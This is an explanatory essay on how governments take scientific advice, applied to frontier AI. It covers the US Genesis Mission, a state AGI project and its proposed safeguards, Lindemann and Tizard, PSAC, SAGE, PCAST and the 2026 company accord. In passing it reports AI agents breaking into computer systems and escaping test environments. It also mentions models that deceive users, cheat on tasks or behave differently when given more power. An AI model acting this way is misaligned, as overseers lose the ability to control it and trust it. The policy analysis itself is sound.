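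The first Genesis supercomputer, Lux, went live in November 2026. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux ranked 14th on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD. The rank is a poor guide to how Lux compares with companies' machines. The list uses a test of high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for physics simulations than for training AI, and companies rarely enter their largest AI systems.

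Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has a much bigger plan for a centre with the computing power of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Argonne says it would be the largest AI computing resource in the world dedicated to science, engineering and medicine. Elon Musk's company xAI was running a cluster with that many chips, of an older type, in Memphis in 2024. In July 2026 Argonne was still asking industry how to build and pay for its centre.

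Companies supply much of what Genesis uses. In October 2026, eleven of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The total is twice what the administration requested for the office running the mission, although credits are worth less to a laboratory than cash because it can spend them only with the company that gave them. The contributions also make the government a large user of products that other officials have to judge.

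The results so far are mostly projects that have just begun. Gil said in June that the department had received a record number of proposals, over 5,000 (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In July the department selected 278. Universities led 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

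By October the total was 297. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists twelve larger awards worth $159 million. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of a fusion device to help operate the real one. In another, a team in San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger. It is too early to know whether any of this will double productivity. Gil also wants Congress to write the mission into law so that it can outlast the current administration.

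### How frontier AI differs from the bomb project

General Groves built most of what the bomb project needed, and the government owned it. Companies now control most of the machines that train frontier models, and even public projects depend on private money and chips. Argonne expects the first phase of its centre to need at least $6 billion of private finance over 18 months. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two new supercomputers for Los Alamos using Nvidia processors, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). A government that wanted to lead in frontier AI quickly would have to buy, hire or seize much of what it needed.

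Equipping a state-run laboratory to work at the frontier of AI would be expensive. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres, and early in 2026 Amazon alone forecast about $200 billion for the year. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of annual US economic output. The same share today would be around $120 billion, a hundred times the 2027 budget request for the Genesis office, but still much less than the four companies spend. CERN's annual budget, a little over a billion Swiss francs, would cover very little of the cost.

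Pay has changed even more. Most physicists who joined the war effort stayed on a university or company payroll and gave up little money. In 2025 the press reported that Meta had offered one young AI researcher about $250 million over four years. The main US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Contractors run most of the national laboratories and can pay more than that, but cannot come close to the top offers. Some researchers would accept the difference for a cause they believed in, as some in government institutes already do. Pay mattered less to recruitment at Los Alamos in 1943, because many of the young men there would otherwise have been in the army.

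The bomb project also had a fixed target. A working bomb would have been just as useful a year later if the war had still been going on, whereas an AI project has to catch up with competitors who keep improving. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's o1 model scored 2 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its successor o3 scored 25 per cent a few months later. Federal funding takes about a year to start arriving after it is requested. Bush got round this delay by letting contractors start on a letter of intent, and a modern project would need something similar.

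A large AI project would be harder to hide than Los Alamos, and its results would be easier to steal. Belfield estimates that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. The site would be visible from satellites, and power companies and chip suppliers would know about it. The finished model is a file of weights, and a thief who copied it would need only enough computers to run the model, far fewer than it took to train. By contrast, when Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, Soviet engineers still had to build reactors to make the plutonium. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

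In July 1945 everyone at the test site in New Mexico could see that the bomb worked. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a government could spend years arguing about whether it had arrived. Recognising that a system was safe would be harder still. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that scientists disagree about how difficult alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, is. Project leaders could check whether models deceive their users or cheat on tasks, and whether the fixes keep working as models grow. These checks are useful, but a model that passed every test might still behave differently once it had more power. Genesis has a milder form of the problem with its goal of doubling productivity. Almost a year after the mission began, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) announced a research programme on how science itself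 works, to support that goal.

### The case for a state project

Security is probably the best reason for a state project. Hastings-Woodhouse reports RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign states without government help. A state laboratory could put guards, vetted staff and counter-intelligence around a few sites. But a government can provide most of that without owning the models, just as it already protects secrets inside private arms companies. Heavy security also did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while he worked at Los Alamos.

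Supporters also argue that a single project would be easier to control. A company that stops to fix a safety problem may lose customers to a competitor, while a state monopoly has no domestic competitor and could wait. This advantage depends on the people in charge being willing to wait. The US-China commission wanted a project in order to go faster, and a government afraid of China might feel more pressure to hurry than a company does.

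The third argument is about alignment research. Nobody knows which approach will work, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving each a separate team inside the project, as Bush's office did with the methods of making bomb material. Those teams would have the newest models and a lot of computing power, which academic researchers usually lack. That would be an advantage, but a government could also give researchers computing power and require companies to open their models to them. Merging the companies would leave fewer independent groups to find each other's mistakes.

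### The case against it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the main published criticism of a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that such a project assumes rivals would not respond. In their view, China would notice the project and fear that whoever first built superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could dominate everyone else. China might then race, or try to stop the project through spying, cyberattacks on the training run or, in the worst case, attacks on the data centres. They expect the United States to treat a Chinese project the same way. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think governments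 should try to keep it stable.

One reply is that private projects could provoke the same reaction. If China fears superintelligence, it has nearly as much reason to fear a company close to building it. Sabotage may also be less reliable than the paper suggests, because an attacker would have to know when a rival was getting close, and developers could keep copies of their work or spread training across several sites. Still, a national project with a declared aim of winning would make it harder for a rival to believe its intentions were peaceful. Belfield's allied project would reduce this problem among allies but would probably still look hostile to China.

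A state project would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled it might control the most capable AI in the world, with no competing company and perhaps no public record of what the system could do. Hastings-Woodhouse lists a power grab from inside the project among the emergencies the project should prepare for. Secrecy would weaken the usual reply, which is fair when government is open, that elected governments answer to voters and courts while chief executives answer mainly to shareholders. The decisions about the atomic bomb were secret, and neither voters nor most of Congress knew enough to object.

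State-run laboratories could also weaken oversight. After 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that promoting the industry weakened the regulation, and Congress split the commission up in 1974. A government that built its own frontier models would have the same conflict, and its scientists would be assessing a project in which their employer had invested heavily.

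### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safeguards in case a government centralises AGI development, without taking a position on whether one should. The first concerns how bad news reaches senior leaders. Technical teams would report on a model's abilities at regular intervals, whenever they had increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Companies' own rules offer a starting point. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better algorithms, while Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold one.

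Urgent warnings would go through an emergency channel modelled on one that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also use a formal dissent channel, of a kind that James Franck and Leo Szilard did not have in 1945. A representative would keep the staff anonymous, and someone would have to resolve their complaint.

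The second safeguard is a set of rules for stopping. The project would define in advance which risks require a halt, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the developers would have to make a safety case, a written argument with evidence that it was safe to continue. An internal audit team would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that nobody assessed their own work.

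Three of the proposals deal with problems particular to AI and to rivalry between states. One group would track other countries' progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of a model. Another would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to a future agreement, perhaps using features built into chips. The project would also limit how far AI systems could do AI research themselves, with closer supervision as the research sped up.

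The remaining safeguard is a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or refuse important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom to act. The nearest American precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, is weaker. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The board can investigate and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot close a plant.

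Even this limited role led to a dispute over access. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed which facilities the board could review and what information it could get. The board objected, and Congress strengthened its legal right of access the following year. Officials would have more reason to withhold information from an AI board with a veto, so the law would need to give the board the right to see the models and test results from the beginning. The board would also need members who understood frontier AI but had no stake in the project, and a single national project would employ many of the people with that expertise.

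## Councils and personal advisers to presidents and prime ministers

The influence of advisers to a president or prime minister depends on whether the leader wants to hear from them, and a leader who stops listening usually doesn't have to explain why. Advisers rarely have legal rights like those Congress could give an AI oversight board, such as the right to inspect models and refuse a training run.

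Leaders get scientific advice mainly from one trusted adviser or from a council of part-time members. A single adviser can answer the same day and may see whatever the leader sees. A council is slower and finds it harder to keep secrets, but its members can catch each other's mistakes. Some governments have had both at once, with the personal adviser chairing the council.

### Lindemann, Tizard and the bombing of German cities

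When Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, he made Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and his friend for almost twenty years, his personal scientific adviser. Lindemann ran a small office, staffed mostly by economists, that checked other departments' figures. Until Lindemann's appointment, his rival Henry Tizard had been more influential. From 1935 Tizard chaired the Air Ministry committee that backed radar. Lindemann joined it that year and fought so hard over priorities that two other members resigned, after which the ministry re-formed the committee without him.

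On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a short note on what bombing could do to Germany. Surveys of British towns after German raids suggested that a ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless. An average British bomber would drop about 40 tons before the enemy shot it down, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on the built-up areas of Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million people there would lose their homes. Lindemann thought this would break the country's spirit.

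Tizard accepted Lindemann's arithmetic but not his inputs. He expected about 7,000 bombers, and he thought crews would get only about a quarter of their bombs onto the target. On those figures, the campaign would do serious damage but would not be decisive by 1943. Patrick Blackett, a physicist at the Admiralty, also thought the estimate was several times too high. Lindemann replied that he had simplified the sum to save Churchill the trouble, and that the conclusion did not depend on exact figures. Ministers asked a judge, John Singleton, for a second opinion on the bombing, but his report in May was too cautious to settle the matter, and the bombing went ahead.

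The novelist C. P. Snow made this dispute famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960, which he published as *Science and Government*. Snow had trained as a scientist, recruited scientists for the wartime government and admired Tizard. According to Snow, the survey of bomb damage after the war showed that Lindemann's estimate had been ten times too high. He concluded that a leader should never have a single scientist among people who know no science. This is dangerous even if the scientist is wise, because nobody else can check what the scientist tells them. Snow also warned that people who work on a weapon in secret tend to overrate it.

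Historians and some of Lindemann's colleagues have objected to much of Snow's account. The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on city centres on 14 February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann wrote his note, so he was defending an existing policy. Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, the official historians of the bombing campaign, still thought the note important because it came when the other services wanted the bombers for themselves. Tizard did not oppose bombing in principle. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry and had studied under Lindemann, thought Snow had exaggerated Lindemann's hostility to radar, and Snow partly conceded the point in a postscript in 1962. In *Warfare State* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that the British state was full of scientists and engineers, which makes Snow's picture of one expert among the ignorant misleading.

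Lindemann's private access to Churchill had also been useful. In 1941 he arranged for a civil servant, David Butt, to study photographs that bombers took during raids. Butt found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The Air Force had little reason to bring that result to the prime minister.

A weaker form of Snow's warning still holds after these corrections. Tizard saw the note and answered it, but no procedure required anyone to settle whose figures were right before the government relied on them. Forecasts about frontier AI often have the same structure as Lindemann's calculation. An estimate of the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, multiplies guesses about how many attackers will use a model, how much it will help them and how well defenders will respond. Modest optimism or pessimism at each step can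 make the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later President Eisenhower met a science advisory committee that Truman had created in 1951 inside a defence planning office, where it had little contact with the president. Its chairman, Isidor Rabi, urged Eisenhower to appoint a full-time adviser. In November Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of MIT, and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

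The committee had about eighteen members, at first mostly physicists. They had security clearances, kept their jobs in universities and companies, and came to Washington for a couple of days a month. Panels of outside consultants did much of the detailed work. The president's full-time science adviser chaired the committee, so its views reached the president through someone who saw him regularly. The committee advised in confidence, and the president decided what to publish.

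Its early advice was influential. Killian and the committee helped persuade Eisenhower to put space exploration under a civilian agency, NASA. In 1963, Kennedy published a report by the committee that supported much of Rachel Carson's case in *Silent Spring*, which had accused the chemical industry of poisoning wildlife. *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), by the historian Zuoyue Wang, argues that the committee was most valuable when it told presidents what technology could not do. For example, its members doubted that a nuclear-powered bomber would ever be useful, and Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961.

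Such doubts became harder to keep private once Congress and the public were arguing about the same projects. In January 1967 President Johnson asked the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether a defence against Soviet missiles would work and whether he should build one, and they said no. Johnson approved a smaller system later that year, with China as the stated threat. In March 1968 Hans Bethe, a former member of the committee, and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who served two separate terms on it, used only public information to explain in *Scientific American* how cheap decoys could defeat such a system.

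Nixon revised the plan in 1969, and several former presidential advisers testified against it. The administration also sought scientists' support. When asked which independent scientists had reviewed the new plan, the deputy defence secretary named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who then told the Senate that the two had talked about it after meeting by chance at an airport. The system survived a tied Senate vote that August, but the Army ran its only site for a few months before closing it in 1976.

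The dispute over the supersonic transport, a planned American rival to Concorde, was more damaging. In 1969 Garwin chaired a review of the aircraft for the White House science office. The review recommended that the government stop funding the prototypes because of the aircraft's noise and poor commercial prospects. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, also advised against the subsidy. Nixon went ahead anyway and kept the review secret, and DuBridge then defended the programme in public. Garwin testified against it in Congress in 1970, again without revealing anything confidential.

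Congress ended funding for the supersonic transport in March 1971. Citizens had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain Garwin's review of the project. In April, an appeals court ruled that the White House science office was a government agency covered by the Act. The White House released the review in August, five months after the vote in which Congress might have used it.

Nixon's staff regarded Garwin's testimony as disloyal. A president who expects his advisers to campaign against his decisions may stop asking them frank questions, or may appoint only people who agree with him. But if advisers could never speak publicly about subjects they had studied for the president, Congress would lose its best witnesses on the projects the government most wanted to defend. Garwin believed he had to keep his advice to the president secret but could still speak publicly about the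 aircraft.

After his re-election Nixon accepted the committee members' resignations and did not replace them. In January 1973 he announced that he would abolish the White House science office as well. The supersonic transport and missile defence were among the reasons, but many academic scientists had also opposed the Vietnam War, and the Pentagon and other agencies had built up their own experts since 1957. The director of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, also became science adviser but had little access to Nixon. In 1976 Congress re-established a White House science office by law so that a president could no longer remove it at will, though councils of outside scientists still depend on each president.

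### Britain's emergency group and Covid-19

In an emergency, a government may have only days to find the right experts. Britain uses the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met under that name in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and has since met about volcanic ash, the Fukushima nuclear accident, floods and Ebola. The Cabinet Office calls SAGE when the ministers and officials running the response to a crisis, who meet as COBR, need scientific advice. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, a senior civil servant, chairs it, usually jointly with the Chief Medical Officer in a health emergency.

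The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no fixed membership. The chairs choose people for each emergency, and often for each meeting, from universities, public agencies and government. Outside scientists are unpaid. Specialist groups on subjects such as modelling and behaviour write papers, which SAGE turns into a consensus statement telling ministers what the scientists think and how confident they are. SAGE does not weigh economic costs, and ministers need not follow its advice.

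The group first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020. At first the government did not name the participants. In April newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had attended meetings. The government said he had only listened and asked questions, but critics could not check this because it had not published any minutes. It published most participants' names in early May and began publishing minutes at the end of the month. By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public.

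Publishing SAGE's minutes made it easier to see when ministers rejected its advice. On 21 September 2020 SAGE listed a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", first among the measures for immediate consideration. Boris Johnson chose milder restrictions. The government published the minutes on 12 October, and the leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker the next day. England went into a second lockdown on 5 November.

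The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, has examined this advice in two reports. The first, on preparedness, was published in July 2024 and found that the government had planned for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and that its advisory groups suffered from groupthink. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, while advisers had too little freedom to dissent. Hallett recommended that outside "red teams" test the government's assumptions.

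The second report, in November 2025, covered the main political decisions. Hallett judged the government's response in early 2020 "too little, too late" and called February a lost month. Citing modelling, she found that a lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, and it does not mean that scientists had clearly asked for a lockdown by 16 March. Hallett also found no basis in behavioural science for some officials' worry that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early.

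Hallett was less critical of SAGE itself, which she thought had given high-quality advice at great speed. One of its main difficulties was that ministers did not tell it clearly what they were trying to achieve. Scientists asked to model an epidemic need to know whether the aim is to suppress the virus or to keep hospitals from overflowing. She also wanted SAGE to include representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and to recruit experts openly, because people already known to the chairs had an advantage.

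UK ministers often said in 2020 that they were "following the science". Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the phrase became a millstone around the scientists' necks. It made political choices look like scientific ones and exposed advisers to public anger over those choices.

The UK Cabinet Office could call the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for an emergency involving AI, such as a large cyberattack by an AI agent. SAGE's experts would probably depend on the AI's developer for most of the evidence, whereas during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, public hospitals and surveys supplied much of the data.

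### American rules on balance and openness

Since 1972 the Federal Advisory Committee Act has governed most panels of outsiders that advise the US president or federal agencies. Congress passed it partly because industry committees had been advising officials in private on how to regulate their own industries. Each committee must have a written charter and renew it every two years. A federal official attends the meetings and can end them. The committee must announce meetings in advance, open them to the public and make its minutes and papers available, although officials can close a session that deals with secrets.

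The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the work the committee has to do. The Act does not define balance, and judges disagree about how far they can enforce the rule. In 2020 a federal judge enforced it against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The ruling delayed the commission's report, which was eventually published with a disclaimer. A committee can avoid some of the Act's openness rules by having a smaller working group draft a report in private and then adopting the draft at a public meeting.

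Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing. The response can be brief, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to give one, but Nixon did not have even this duty when he received Garwin's review.

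### Trump's science council

The present successor to Eisenhower's committee is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which the first President Bush created in 1990. Each president appoints a new set of unpaid members. Biden's first list, in 2021, had 30 people, including Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, and senior scientists from Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of the 30 were university researchers, and 20 belonged to the national academies, whose members elect new ones for achievements in research. In 2024 Biden's council published a report on using AI in research.

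Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order in January 2025 and appointed its first 13 members on 25 March 2026. Nearly all are current or former chief executives of technology companies, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist who works on quantum computers. In Trump's first term, Taylor notes, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists, five were research heads or chief technology officers, and only two were chief executives.

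The White House has justified the council mostly in terms of economic competition. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump's order called technological dominance a matter of national security. The council's co-chairs are the investor David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Sacks said the council's recommendations would help America win in AI. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* describes the council's subject as the effect of new technologies on American workers. It also traces the council to Roosevelt's science board of 1933 but does not mention Nixon's decision to do without one.

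There is a reasonable case for these appointments. Chief executives know what their companies are about to build and can act on what the council recommends. Trump is also more likely to listen to people he chose and already talks to. The Covid-19 Inquiry showed that good advice achieves little when leaders and scientists do not understand each other. The council should do well on relevance, in Cash and colleagues' terms.

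The main objection to the council's membership is about legitimacy, though it also affects credibility. Several members would gain or lose a great deal from the policies they advise on. The government also funds projects involving their companies, including the Genesis work of Lisa Su's AMD and Bob Mumgaard's Commonwealth Fusion Systems. US law restricts advisers' work on matters that affect their own finances, but officials can grant waivers, and the rules are looser for broad policy than for a decision about one company. The council also has gaps in expertise. No member is an academic who studies AI, biology or the labour market, although workers are supposed to be the council's focus.

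The first 13 members of Trump's council did not represent the whole AI industry. Goldman points out that they did not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk or anyone from Microsoft. Trump could fill those gaps, because the council can have up to 24 members and the White House promised more appointments.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the company accord

In September 2026, after months of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, Trump invited the heads of the leading developers to the White House. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

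The companies promised to put internal controls on their models and give staff enough authority to oversee them. They also agreed to hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee at each company review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

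Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already doing part of this. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In the accord, the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn their promises into law over time.

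On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. None of the four made a career in science. Kupor used to help run the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

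The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory budget or authority of its own and answers to Trump and his chief of staff (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its formal job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and public groups. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), it also has to reconcile cabinet members who disagree sharply about AI.

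Its leaders do have powers through their own agencies. Ferguson's agency had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests models, over agents that escaped from test environments. The investigation gives the companies a reason to cooperate, but may also make them careful about what they tell a body that Ferguson helps lead. Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

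The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days. It set up three committees (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). Michael's committee is to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. Kupor's deals with critical infrastructure and Ferguson's with law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director lead separate work on putting the accord into practice. They might let the industry set up its own standards body, according to Daws (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). The members did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

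The accord had no timetable until December, when the Force agreed one with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first board review. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so meeting the deadlines would not in itself establish that the audits are independent.

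At the October meeting, the task force commissioned a report from PCAST on three areas of AI risk: cyber threats to critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and who controls models and is accountable for what they do (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Reuters reports that Sacks will lead the study. A month before the meeting, Sacks told an interviewer that fears about AI were turning into "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

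The study will therefore judge some companies whose leaders sit on the council. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord, and Brin co-founded a third company that signed it. These members may know more than most outsiders about how hard models are to control, and an alarming report from the council would be hard to dismiss. But a reassuring one would persuade few people who were already worried. The council could make it more believable by publishing its evidence, naming the outside experts it consulted and printing any dissent.

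The report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, but it is not yet late, because the Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027. The Advisory Committee Act should apply to PCAST, so the council would normally adopt the report at an open meeting, and Trump would then have a year to respond to Congress. The Act exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials, so it probably does not cover the Force, which can meet in private. The Force has no testers of its own, though the White House already has the informal channel to the Commerce Department's testing centre that PBS News described.

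### The British prime minister's adviser on AI

Britain has relied more on a single adviser. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made the technology investor Matt Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities. Clifford had just written a plan for the government with 50 recommendations, mostly about using AI and building data centres, and the government agreed to take all of them forward. Some critics objected to his investments in technology companies. He left that summer, and Jade Leung took over as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI.

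Leung had worked on policy at OpenAI and was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. She kept that post while advising the prime minister, so he could hear about the institute's tests from someone who helped run it. The arrangement avoided one of the problems Snow described, because a large team of scientists supported her. It also meant that the prime minister's main AI adviser had a stake in the institute's budget and reputation.

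Leung's work went well beyond safety. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres. Promotion and safety conflict less here than at the Atomic Energy Commission, because an adviser does not regulate anyone. But a prime minister who hears about growth and danger from the same person may not notice when that person has traded one against the other. Outsiders would not notice either, because Britain has no equivalent of the Advisory Committee Act for personal advisers, and its freedom of information law lets ministers withhold advice on policy they are still making.

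On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists two new roles for her, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which she will combine with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. This taskforce is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which became the institute. The announcement does not identify the new taskforce's members or explain what it can decide, though Leung's title suggests that security is only part of its work.

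Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, praised Leung and said she would continue her work in government. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course", without naming a candidate or a date.

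## Independent bodies that carry out studies for governments and legislatures

Nixon got rid of his science advisers by accepting their resignations. An organisation with its own members, contracts and reputation is harder to remove, and it can spend months on a question that a personal adviser would have to answer in a day. But it needs someone to pay for its next study, and American officials and politicians have repeatedly used that need against bodies whose advice they disliked.

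### JASON

JASON is a group of academic scientists with security clearances who spend about six weeks together each summer on problems that defence and other agencies bring them. Physicists founded it in 1960, partly to bring a younger generation into work that veterans of the wartime laboratories had been doing. Members keep their university posts and earn a daily fee. MITRE, a non-profit company, has long handled the contracts.

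A US government agency proposes a question to JASON, an independent group of scientists, and pays for the study. JASON can turn the question down, and it chooses its own new members. Its members can read secret documents and question the people who run a weapons programme, which most academics cannot do. The sponsoring agency decides whether to release the report, and many reports stay classified.

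JASON's access to secret evidence mattered in 1995, when the United States was deciding what kind of nuclear test ban to support. Some officials wanted to keep the right to carry out very small tests. JASON studied the question for the Energy Department with the help of veteran bomb designers, and concluded that small tests would add little to a good programme of inspection and research. That August, President Clinton backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Few other scientists could have given a credible answer, because the evidence was secret and the weapons laboratories had an interest in testing.

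JASON did less well at forecasting AI. In a January 2017 study summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, it told the Pentagon that AI was very important to its missions. But it also thought that artificial general intelligence attracted far more attention than such a small field deserved, and it dismissed the idea that AI was a realistic threat to humanity, according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. This described the field reasonably well in 2016 but was a poor guide to the next ten years. The study's warning that engineers had no good way to verify deep learning systems has held up better.

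JASON has twice nearly lost its funding, and survived because it had more than one customer and some support in Congress. In 2002 the Pentagon research agency DARPA, which then oversaw the group, wanted to appoint three new members itself. After a public squabble, the Pentagon moved the funding to another office, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group POGO. That office was reportedly behind the Pentagon's decision to drop JASON in 2019. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency kept the group alive with a short contract (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). The contract was worth $5 million and covered three studies over eight months (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). In December 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON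 under a different office, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

### The National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, but they have advised the US government since Lincoln signed the first academy's charter in 1863. About 6,000 experts a year volunteer for their projects. An agency or another sponsor pays for a study and works out the question with the Academies' staff. An internal committee must then approve the question and the budget, according to the Academies' guide to the process.

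Congress wrote separate rules for these study committees in 1997, after a court ruled that they fell under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* bars an agency from using a committee's advice if any federal official managed or controlled the committee. The Academy must name the members, open its evidence-gathering meetings and publish the final report. If the report contains secrets, the Academy must publish a shortened version without them. A sponsor therefore cannot withhold a study the way Nixon withheld Garwin's review of the supersonic transport, but no official has to respond to the study.

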